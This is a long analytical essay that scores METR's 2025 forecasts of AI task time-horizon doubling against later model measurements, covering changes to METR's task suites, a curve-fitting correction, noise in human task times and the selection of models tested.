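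That line changes a lot when one model is removed. Its doubling time is 177 days without Opus 4.5 and 125 days without Codex-Max. On a ratio scale, the halfway point between the two forecasts is 161 days, so the year's records were somewhat closer to the slow trend until METR published Opus 4.5's score on 19 December. That score moved them closer to the fast trend.

No single model could have settled the question, because the two trends' forecasts were still less than one doubling apart in late November. The 2025 data ruled out an eight-hour horizon by August, which Greenblatt had considered possible, and made a doubling time longer than seven months unlikely. They favoured a doubling time of around five months, and the four-month trend was a better guess than the seven-month one only if Opus 4.5's result was not a fluke.

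## Which trend did the models released since December 2025 follow?

Newer models soon surpassed Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 seventeen days after Opus 4.5, on 11 December 2025, and METR measured its horizon at 5.9 hours. By April 2026 the record had reached about 17 hours, while the seven-month trend predicted less than four and the four-month trend about ten.

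The table below continues the scoring on TH1.1, using the values METR corrected in March 2026. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* lists the corrected figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon on this suite; one doubles every 213 days and the other every 122. The numbers in brackets are errors in doublings, and a plus sign means the model beat the forecast.

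| Model | Release | Measured horizon | Slow trend | Fast trend | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 2.6 hours (+1.20) | 5.2 hours (+0.18) | 113 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.1 hours (+1.96) | 7.1 hours (+0.75) | 97 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.2 hours (+0.99) | 7.7 hours (−0.27) | 134 days |
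| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | about 17 hours | 3.8 hours (+2.18) | 10.1 hours (+0.75) | 100 days |

All four models were closer to the fast trend. The slow trend's predictions were too low by an average of 1.6 doublings, a factor of three, while the fast trend's were off by about half a doubling. For the 2025 models on TH1, the average errors were 0.45 doublings for the slow trend and 0.28 for the fast one. Part of the increase in error comes from the switch to TH1.1, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. But most of the increase in the slow trend's error is what a forecast with too long a doubling time should produce over time.

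The table and its averages leave out GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, two OpenAI models that METR also measured. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day as Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 followed a month later. To be closer to the fast trend than to the slow one, GPT-5.3-Codex needed a horizon of more than 4.7 hours, and GPT-5.4 needed one of more than 5.3 hours.

Nearly all of the lead over the fast trend came with Opus 4.6, which was released 73 days after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon, a doubling time of about 58 days. Mythos Preview followed 61 days later with a horizon about 40% longer, a doubling time of 121 days, which almost exactly matches the fast trend. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had considered a similar reading of o3, as a one-time jump followed by a return to the historical seven-month rate. After the Opus 4.6 jump, the pace was close to the four-month rate instead.

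Opus 4.6's confidence interval began at 5.3 hours, so it also excluded the slow trend's prediction of 3.1 hours. If the trend's starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, had been 94 minutes, the top of its interval on TH1, the prediction would have been 4.8 hours, still below Opus 4.6's interval. METR's intervals are somewhat too narrow because METR treats the human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%, which would lower the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval to about 4.7 hours. The slow trend's prediction would fall just inside the interval only if both changes were made.

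### The 16-hour ceiling

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 suite. A good estimate of the 50% point needs both long tasks that the model mostly fails and shorter ones that it mostly completes.

Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated human times of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. (METR's count of 31 long tasks includes those of exactly eight hours, which probably explains much of the difference.) When a model passes more than half of even the longest tasks, its time-horizon estimate depends on extending the curve past the longest task, because the data don't include the point where its success rate drops below half.

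With so few long tasks, a single result can change the estimated horizon substantially. If the 19 tasks alone determined the horizon, and the odds of success fell to 55% of their previous value with each doubling of task length, as in the o1 example, turning one task from a consistent failure into a consistent success would raise the success rate by about five percentage points and lengthen a 12-hour horizon to about 15 hours. The real fit uses all 228 tasks, which reduces the effect, but the shorter tasks provide little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

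METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the long tasks added to its new suite had lowered the top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, released a week after that report, the top was 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post from before METR published its Mythos Preview result, proposed a simple remedy of adding tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. It asked why METR, which had the money, had not done so. One likely reason is the amount of skilled work needed to time people on long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that people usually make about four attempts at each task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so sixteen such tasks would need as many hours as all the timed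 attempts behind the original suite. Cotra also expected her colleagues at METR to struggle to write enough new tasks of a similar kind to measure models through the end of 2026.

Cotra also raised the deeper problem that a month-long software project can be divided among several people, who often finish it sooner. A one-hour debugging task can't usefully be split this way, because each step depends on the one before. Cotra suspected that many month-long projects are really collections of tasks of a few weeks each. METR's definition excludes work of that kind, since it does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. If nearly all long software projects can be broken up, there may be few tasks left with which to measure a horizon of several hundred hours. Cotra's colleague Tom proposed instead measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

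The ceiling limits what Mythos Preview's score can show, but the score still counts against the slow trend. The halfway point between the two forecasts on the model's release date was 6.2 hours. For Mythos Preview to belong with the slow trend, its true horizon would have to be about the same as that of GPT-5.2, which is four months older. Nobody has suggested that. It is much harder to say whether Mythos Preview was on the fast trend or well above it, because ten hours and 17 hours are less than a doubling apart. METR also tested an early version of the model, so the released one may have been stronger.

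A model reached the suite's 16-hour limit in April 2026, about eleven weeks ahead of the four-month trend and more than fourteen months ahead of the seven-month trend. Starting from 60 minutes, the four-month trend reaches 16 hours in late June 2026, and the seven-month trend in late June 2027.

### Models that METR judged without a horizon

METR had no suite that could measure the next models, so for a while it assessed them qualitatively. The first was Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. In a summary published on 9 June, METR (2026) described the model's results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance in capability.

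METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper limit on what the model could do. This was a smaller test than a full horizon measurement, which involves running a model six times on each task, checking the runs for cheating and repeating those that break, and usually takes at least one to two weeks. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR could not find an upper limit and said it would need more hard tasks to establish one.

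METR did not specify in its summary which trend it meant, but earlier results help identify it. On 9 June 2026, the slow trend was at 4.6 hours and the fast trend at 14.4. Mythos Preview had scored about 17 hours two months earlier, so Mythos 5 would have been ahead of the fast trend even if it had only matched that score. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was only ten hours, a model that matched it would still have been closer to the fast trend in June.

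The assessment is weaker evidence that Mythos 5 was no more than on-trend. A test that sets no upper limit on a model's ability can show that the model is disappointing, but not whether an improvement is normal or unusually large. METR relied partly on a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic, and said that a more confident judgment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from the company. It concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

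Mythos 5.1 followed later in the year. Anthropic wrote that the model's effect on the pace of its own AI research was in line with current trends, and that METR's external testing was consistent with this. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong commentary on the release, lists some of METR's preliminary tests, including Sunlight and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and adds that Anthropic's main yardstick was its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The original ECI combines many benchmarks into one score and, unlike a time horizon, does not translate that score into human working time.

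On Anthropic's index, Mythos 5.1 was on the trend of the "Mythos era", which began only in spring 2026. This means the model kept up with the most recent pace, whatever that pace is, so the result is not an independent test of a forecast from March 2025.

On 5 November, METR published a much larger assessment, covering Anthropic as a company instead of a single model. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal information to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

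Horizons on TH1 doubled about every 3.8 months between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of the horizon, which nobody has established, twice the pace would mean a doubling about every 1.9 months, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.9 months. That would be faster than the four-month trend. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

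### The November 2026 update

Horizon measurements resumed on 20 November 2026 with a new suite, TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the horizon of public frontier models was doubling every 3.6 months. Their interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, includes four months but not seven. They extrapolated the trend to a 200-hour horizon in July 2027.

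TH2 still measures difficulty in human working time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Models did much worse on the new tasks that require judgment a program cannot score.

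The new suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In TH1.1, 29% were estimates by Nguyen and Fithian's count. Estimates of how long a 100-hour project would take can easily be wrong by a large factor, and if the errors grow with task length, the doubling time will be wrong too.

Both news articles give the original chart's doubling time as four months, so the exponential trend they report as continuing is the four-month trend.

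Faisal, citing The Information, puts the current frontier, which includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one human work week. Counting back from METR's extrapolated 200 hours in July 2027, at one doubling every 3.6 months, gives 40 to 49 hours for late November 2026, depending on the day in July. A 40-hour week is at the lower end of that range.

| | Horizon in late November 2026 | Date of a 200-hour horizon |
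|---|---|---|
| Slow trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 hours | August 2029 |
| Fast trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| METR's November update | about 40 hours | July 2027 |

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the four-month trend's prediction after 21 months was too low by about an eighth of a doubling. The seven-month trend's prediction was too low by 2.3 doublings, and that trend would not reach 40 hours until April 2028. Both predictions are for the date of METR's update, but GPT-6 Astra came out earlier. Predictions for its release date would be somewhat lower, which would put it further ahead of both trends.

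This comparison starts from a TH1.1 score and ends with a TH2 score, so a difference in how the suites rate difficulty would distort it. The halfway point between the forecasts on 20 November was 17 hours, so the seven-month trend would be closer only if TH2 overstated the frontier horizon by a factor of about 2.4 relative to TH1.1. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is nearly enough. But the error would have to affect the long tasks without affecting the one-hour tasks that determine Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. It would also imply that models had made no progress since April, because Mythos Preview scored 17 hours on TH1.1.

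The change of suite is a bigger problem for estimates of the pace within 2026. The longest horizon rose from Mythos Preview's 17 hours in April to 40 or 49 hours in late November. That is 1.2 to 1.5 doublings in 227 days, or one every five to six months. This would be a marked slowdown after the winter, but METR had warned that the 17-hour estimate was unreliable. If Mythos Preview's horizon was really 12 hours and the longest horizon in November was 44, the doubling time since April is 121 days, and there was no slowdown.

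By contrast, the estimated acceleration at Anthropic suggests faster growth. A doubling every 1.9 months would be just outside the interval on TH2, but the lower end of METR's estimate for Anthropic, a speed-up of 1.3 times, would be well inside it. The two results measure different things, since TH2 covers public models from several companies and the other assessment uses an index to assess one company. Together they do not support the idea that growth had fallen back to a seven-month pace by the autumn.

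### How the dated predictions did

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is the most useful one to score because it is specific. She predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours and a doubling time of a little more than six months. That implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised the figure because the recent pace might be faster. The four-month trend from the same starting point gives about 49 hours, above her 80th percentile.

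In March she guessed that by the end of the year the true horizon on tasks like those in METR's suite would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 100 hours by the end of December would take a doubling every 108 days, or about three and a half months. She was not assuming that the winter's pace would last, since doubling every 58 days, as between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, would have led to about 600 hours.

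2026 has a few weeks left. If the frontier stays on METR's 3.6-month trend, it will end the year at roughly 50 to 65 hours. The January median would then be too low by more than one doubling, and the March figure too high by at least two thirds of a doubling. The frontier has probably already passed the top of Cotra's January range, since it was at or above the 80th percentile in November.

Her revision is harder to call wrong because she was forecasting the horizon on tasks like those in the early 2026 suite, and TH2 includes more open-ended work, on which models do worse. Her pace was also almost exactly the one METR later estimated, so most of the shortfall comes from her starting point of 12 hours, which was uncertain. A true horizon of seven hours in February was inside the interval and would have led to about 56 hours by the end of the year at the same pace.

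*METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the January release of TH1.1, predicted that horizon growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Growth had not slowed by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, but the prediction extends through 2027.

Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast, that the task horizon would double about every 170 days for two years, has been less accurate. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on TH1.1, it gives about 24 hours for late November 2026, compared with a frontier of 40 hours or more. He expected a two-week horizon (about 80 hours) around the start of 2028, but on METR's current trend it would arrive in the first months of 2027.

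METR's extrapolation can also be compared with its March 2025 forecasts for month-long tasks (167 hours). At a 3.6-month doubling time, models would reach that length about a month before they reach 200 hours, in June 2027. That is within the period forecast from the fit to recent models, and more than a year before the long-run fit's 80% interval begins.

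## Did changes to the test and the analysis alter the result?

METR replaced its task suite ten months after it published the forecasts, and about a month later it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The new suite made growth since 2023 look faster, mainly because it lowered the scores of the 2023 models. It hardly changed the pace after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is the pace that matters for the two forecasts. The choice of analysis matters most for the newest models. It can more than halve the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, but no analysis METR reported puts the model closer to the seven-month trend than to the four-month one.

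### What METR changed in January 2026

METR added 73 tasks to TH1 and removed 15 to make TH1.1. All the new tasks came from HCAST, METR's existing collection, and had passed quality checks since the original paper. METR also changed 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

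The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 in TH1 to 31 in TH1.1, but METR had timed people on six of the 14 and only five of the 31.

METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, a system it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see whether the move affected scores, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes in Vivaria and 59 in Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 and 270. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse in Inspect, perhaps because Vivaria's prompts suited them better. METR also ran three models on the new tasks, and each had almost the same horizon in both systems. METR concluded that most of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1 came from the change in tasks and from chance variation between runs.

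Chance variation can be large. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 on the same tasks, although its average scores in the two systems did not differ significantly. At 122 minutes, Sonnet 4.5 fit the slow trend better than any other 2025 model. With Inspect scores for both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the slow trend predicts 120 minutes and the fast trend 202, so Sonnet 4.5 is slightly closer to the fast trend.

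### Which models gained and which lost

METR re-estimated the task horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some had never been near the frontier. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the program that lets a model use tools.

The older models' horizons fell. The horizon of GPT-4's March 2023 version fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of its November 2023 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old confidence interval. The newer models' horizons rose by different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 56 minutes to 60. The table shows the rescored results for the four models released after it, with errors in doublings in brackets.

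| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Slow trend on TH1.1 | Fast trend on TH1.1 | Implied doubling time, TH1 and TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 71 (+0.77) | 80 (+0.59) | 68 and 50 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 80 (+0.34) | 98 (+0.04) | 141 and 116 days |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 102 (+1.06) | 152 (+0.49) | 126 and 89 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 146 (+1.13) | 283 (+0.18) | 115 and 113 days |

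All four models beat both forecasts on TH1.1, so the revision made even the fast trend too slow. The slow trend's average error grew from 0.58 to 0.83 doublings, and the fast trend's from 0.15 to 0.32.

The confidence intervals changed more than the ranking. On TH1, every interval contained both predictions. On TH1.1, the intervals for o3 (74 to 201 minutes), GPT-5 (117 to 480) and Opus 4.5 (170 to 729) exclude the slow trend's prediction. All four models' intervals contain the fast trend's prediction. The exclusions are fragile, because the slow trend's predictions would fall inside these intervals if the starting horizon were 70 minutes instead of 60.

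The revision also changed when the growth of 2025 seemed to happen. On TH1, the doubling time was 204 days from o3 to GPT-5, which supported Greenblatt's idea of a single jump with o3, and 102 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. On TH1.1, the doubling times for the same intervals were 137 and 188 days, so the slower growth came later. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 gives nearly the same doubling time on both suites, 124 days on TH1 and 120 days on TH1.1.

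Both figures leave out Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR did not re-estimate. Including them on TH1 gives the 146-day doubling time reported for the year's record-setting models. The 2025 pace therefore depends more on which models METR reran than on the change of tasks.

METR measured the 2026 models only on TH1.1, so they have no scores on the old suite. The four models in the table gained an average of a quarter of a doubling from the change of suite, relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives a rough correction. If the models in the 2026 table gained as much, their scores should all come down by that amount. Opus 4.6 would still be half a doubling above the fast trend, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest of them, would be 0.74 doublings above the slow trend and 0.52 below the fast one.

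### Doubling times under both suites

METR also refitted its trend lines in January 2026. Ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Models in the fit | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite had little chance of changing the long-run figure, so that figure is weaker confirmation of the slow trend than it looks. METR had no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which anchor the early end of the line, so it reused their TH1 values. At the other end, Opus 4.5's 11% gain is 0.15 doublings, compared with about 13 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5. The GPT-4 models changed a lot, but they are close to the middle of the period, where a lower point moves the line down without changing its slope much. METR noted that the new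 points fit a straight line slightly less well, as would be expected if growth sped up partway through.

The fit since 2023 has no such anchor. Its doubling time was 165 days on TH1, slightly closer to the slow trend than to the fast one, and is 131 days on TH1.1, clearly closer to the fast trend. Most of the change comes from the old models. Between GPT-4's March 2023 version and Opus 4.5, there are 0.77 more doublings on TH1.1 than on TH1, and GPT-4's lower score accounts for 0.63 of them. Changing the suite therefore has a large effect on the fast result for this window and a small one for the period after the forecasts.

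METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it admitted that it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. It considered TH1.1 enough of an improvement to justify a small change in what it was measuring. The intervals in the table overstate how much we should expect results from the two suites to differ, because METR calculates them as if it might have drawn an entirely new set of tasks, while TH1 and TH1.1 share most of theirs.

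Analysts also choose the shape of the trend line. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the TH1.1 data and found that they fit about equally well. They gave similar estimates of past growth but very different forecasts, so the choice of shape matters much more for making a new forecast than for scoring an old one.

### The March 2026 correction

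Until 3 March 2026, METR fitted the horizon h and the slope β to each model's results with a penalty that grew with the square of β. This technique, called regularization, is used to stop a fit from following noise too closely, but it made every METR curve shallower than the data justified.

A shallower curve still has to match the model's overall success rate, so it tilts around the middle of the range of task lengths. A strong model's curve crosses 50% among the long tasks, and the tilt moves that crossing to even longer ones. It also moves a weak model's crossing, which is among the short tasks, to even shorter ones. The mistake therefore made growth look faster than it was.

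METR fixed the problem by making the penalty ten thousand times weaker. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, and its lead over the fast trend fell from 1.0 doublings to 0.75. The January doubling times of 131 and 89 days predate the correction, so they are probably a little too short. The effect on the 2025 doubling time is modest. If Opus 4.5 had lost the full 20%, the largest cut to any recent model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had lost nothing, the implied doubling time between them would rise from 113 days to 130.

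At 80% reliability, the penalty had lowered every model's horizon, with the largest reductions for earlier models. Removing it raised the starting point more than the later scores, so the mistake probably does not explain why the November 2025 models fell short at that reliability level.

### Other choices that move the newest models

After METR fixed the mistake, it had several defensible ways to analyse the same runs, and most of them lower the 50% horizons of recent models.

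One problem is that strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so each failure has a large effect on the fit and makes the whole curve shallower. METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model was credited with more passes, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

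Several other curves handle failures on easy tasks better. METR tried a version that gives every model the same slope, one that caps success at 99.5%, and curves of other shapes. To compare them, it left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted results on the omitted family. The version with the shared slope predicted best and puts Opus 4.6's horizon a little above 8 hours.

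The choice of tasks also affects the result. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five remaining tasks from RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of RE-Bench. One RE-Bench task is to train a small chatbot, which Opus 4.5 never managed and Opus 4.6 did every time. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised these tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR said the case illustrates how much a few tasks can matter.

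Errors in the human times also tend to inflate the longest horizons. METR compared repeated human attempts at the same task and checked its estimates against later timings. It found that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones with overestimated lengths.

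To estimate the size of the bias, METR used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added artificial noise to the human times, with 200 runs at each noise level, and measured how much the horizon rose. It then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warned against trusting the exact number, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. In a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

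The next table scores Opus 4.6 under each analysis. On its release date the slow trend predicted 3.1 hours and the fast trend 7.1.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6's runs | Horizon | Error against slow trend | Error against fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, with the penalty | 14.5 hours | +2.23 | +1.02 |
| Corrected fit | 12.0 hours | +1.96 | +0.75 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 hours | +1.55 | +0.33 |
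| Same slope for every model | about 8.4 hours | +1.44 | +0.23 |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | +1.31 | +0.10 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | +1.22 | +0.01 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | +0.79 | −0.42 |

Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the four-month trend in the original analysis but almost exactly on it in several of the others. The choice of analysis therefore affects whether growth was even faster than the four-month forecast, but it does much less to support the seven-month forecast. The lowest figure METR obtained with any combination of methods was 5 hours 9 minutes, still above the halfway point of 4.7 hours. METR could not rule out a noise bias of up to 60%, and cutting the 12-hour figure by that much would leave 4.8 hours.

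These scores all use a starting horizon of 60 minutes, although a different analysis would also change Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result. That change should be small, because METR found that noise in the human times had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, and that the choice of curve generally matters less for models whose horizons are further from the longest tasks in the suite.

### Measured and estimated human times

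Besides being subject to noise, the human times depend on conventions. METR wrote in its January note that an ordinary average would give task times about 25% longer than the geometric mean does, and that top engineers would finish faster than the professionals it hired. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 also tested the effect of counting failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer. This raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10%, as in every other variation. A 10% change is about 12 days on the fast trend and 21 days on the slow one, while the two trends' doubling times are 91 days apart.

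An error that grows with task length does not cancel out in this way, and it matters more over a short period. Suppose that METR's human times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true times for the longest ones. Correcting them would remove one doubling from the measured growth. The horizon doubled about 14 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, so the correction would change the long-run pace by about 7%. It doubled only 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, so the same correction would raise the doubling time over that period from 97 days to 134. The times for long tasks would have to be overstated by a factor of nearly four to raise it to 213 days.

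Such errors could also have made METR's estimate of growth too low. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did this, it would have underestimated how long the long tasks take a typical expert, and therefore the newest models' horizons.

### Is a doubling the same size everywhere?

Even if the human times were perfect, doubling the length of a task might not always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by fitting a spline, a flexible curve, to all 228 tasks and 26 models. To check the result, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their curves scored better than METR's type of fit on all 12 measures they used.

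The improvement came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which lie in the flat stretch. A few of the new horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals. The old and new fits are nearly the same for the strongest models.

The flat stretch matters for growth rates because a model's horizon is the point on the time scale where difficulty matches its ability. The speed at which the horizon grows therefore depends on two things:

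growth of log horizon = growth of ability / slope of the difficulty curve

Where the slope is small, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. Suppose ability grows steadily and the horizon doubles every four months outside the flat stretch. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, or almost 16 months at that rate. If the slope between 2 and 30 minutes is a third of its usual value, the horizon makes the same gain in about five months, and a trend line fitted to that period has a doubling time of around six weeks. Extending that line past 30 minutes would greatly overestimate later growth.

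Several of the 2024 models behind the fast trend were in or near the flat stretch, and TH1.1 moves the early ones deeper into it. On the new suite, GPT-4o has a horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour, which gives a doubling time of roughly 80 days. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time was about 120 days. A flat stretch would produce that slowdown, but it may only reflect error in GPT-4o's score. If GPT-4o's horizon were 10 minutes, the top of its interval, the earlier doubling time would be about 115 days.

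Another result from Nguyen and Fithian suggests that METR's published figures are less affected than this reasoning implies. They estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, then rescaled the estimates to fit METR's chart. The rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's figures, with a correlation measure (R²) of 0.996. METR fits a straight line to tasks of all lengths, so the flat stretch has little influence on the line. METR's chart is close to a chart of ability with the axis labeled in minutes. On that reading, the fast growth of 2024 was mostly a real gain in ability, and the error is in calling the result a time horizon for models scored between 2 and 30 minutes.

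Neither reading affects the scores of later models much, since every projection starts at about an hour. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their method does not use release dates. Their warning is about tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours that TH1.1 covers, where nobody knows whether the curve stays straight. Kinniment and colleagues measured the models of November 2026 on TH2, whose tasks extend into that range. The 3.6-month doubling time overstates the growth in ability if difficulty levels off there, and understates it if difficulty rises more steeply.

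## Which releases counted as tests, and did the choice tilt the result?

In 2025, the choice of models affected the result so much that leaving out a single release could change which trend fit better. By April 2026, the choice mattered much less. At 50% reliability on TH1.1, the four-month trend has the smaller average error whether the score covers every measured model, only the record-setters, or only one developer's models. The seven-month trend fits better only on the older suite, and only if weak models are included or the score uses 80% horizons.

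### Who decides what becomes a data point

METR chooses which models to test, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Because its capacity is limited, it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own. It also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. In early September 2026, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, and the newest entry in its log, from 8 May, was Claude Mythos Preview.

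That list needs updating. Claude Mythos 5 belongs on it, at least for TH1.1, because METR assessed the model in June without estimating a horizon. GPT-6 Astra does not belong on it, because Faisal names that model among those in the November update.

The gaps could tilt the score either way. A model released on 1 May 2026 needed a horizon of about 6.9 hours to be closer to the fast trend than to the slow one. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would have met that threshold, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 6.4 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at about 5.8 hours after METR's March correction, would not. If the three unmeasured models resembled those two, they would have counted for the slow trend. The suite's 16-hour limit tilts the score toward the slow trend, because it keeps METR from measuring the strongest models.

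The result also depended on when horizons were published. By 18 December 2025, companies had released four frontier models in about a month: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Only Codex-Max had a published horizon by then, and it was closer to the slow trend. METR published Opus 4.5's horizon the next day, and those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in early February, 77 and 55 days after their release. All three were closer to the fast trend. In February, METR also added a TH1.1 score for Codex-Max, which it had left out of its January re-estimate. That score, 237 minutes, was closer to the fast trend too.

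METR says it always publishes its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. The log includes weak results, such as 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, which is evidence that METR doesn't hold back results that spoil a trend. But the policy doesn't cover which models METR chooses to test, and a task suite that is too easy for a model can prevent METR from getting a usable estimate.

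### Why record-setters tend to score too high

A model can set a record partly because its estimate came out high by chance. Suppose two companies release equally strong models and METR's estimates for them have independent errors. The higher estimate will then be too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and people will treat it as the frontier.

This bias grows with the noise in the estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval on TH1.1, 32 to 106 minutes, implies a standard deviation of about 0.44 doublings. Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, implies about 0.93. Picking the higher-scoring of two equally capable models would therefore inflate the starting horizon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, by about a quarter of a doubling and Opus 4.6's by about half a doubling.

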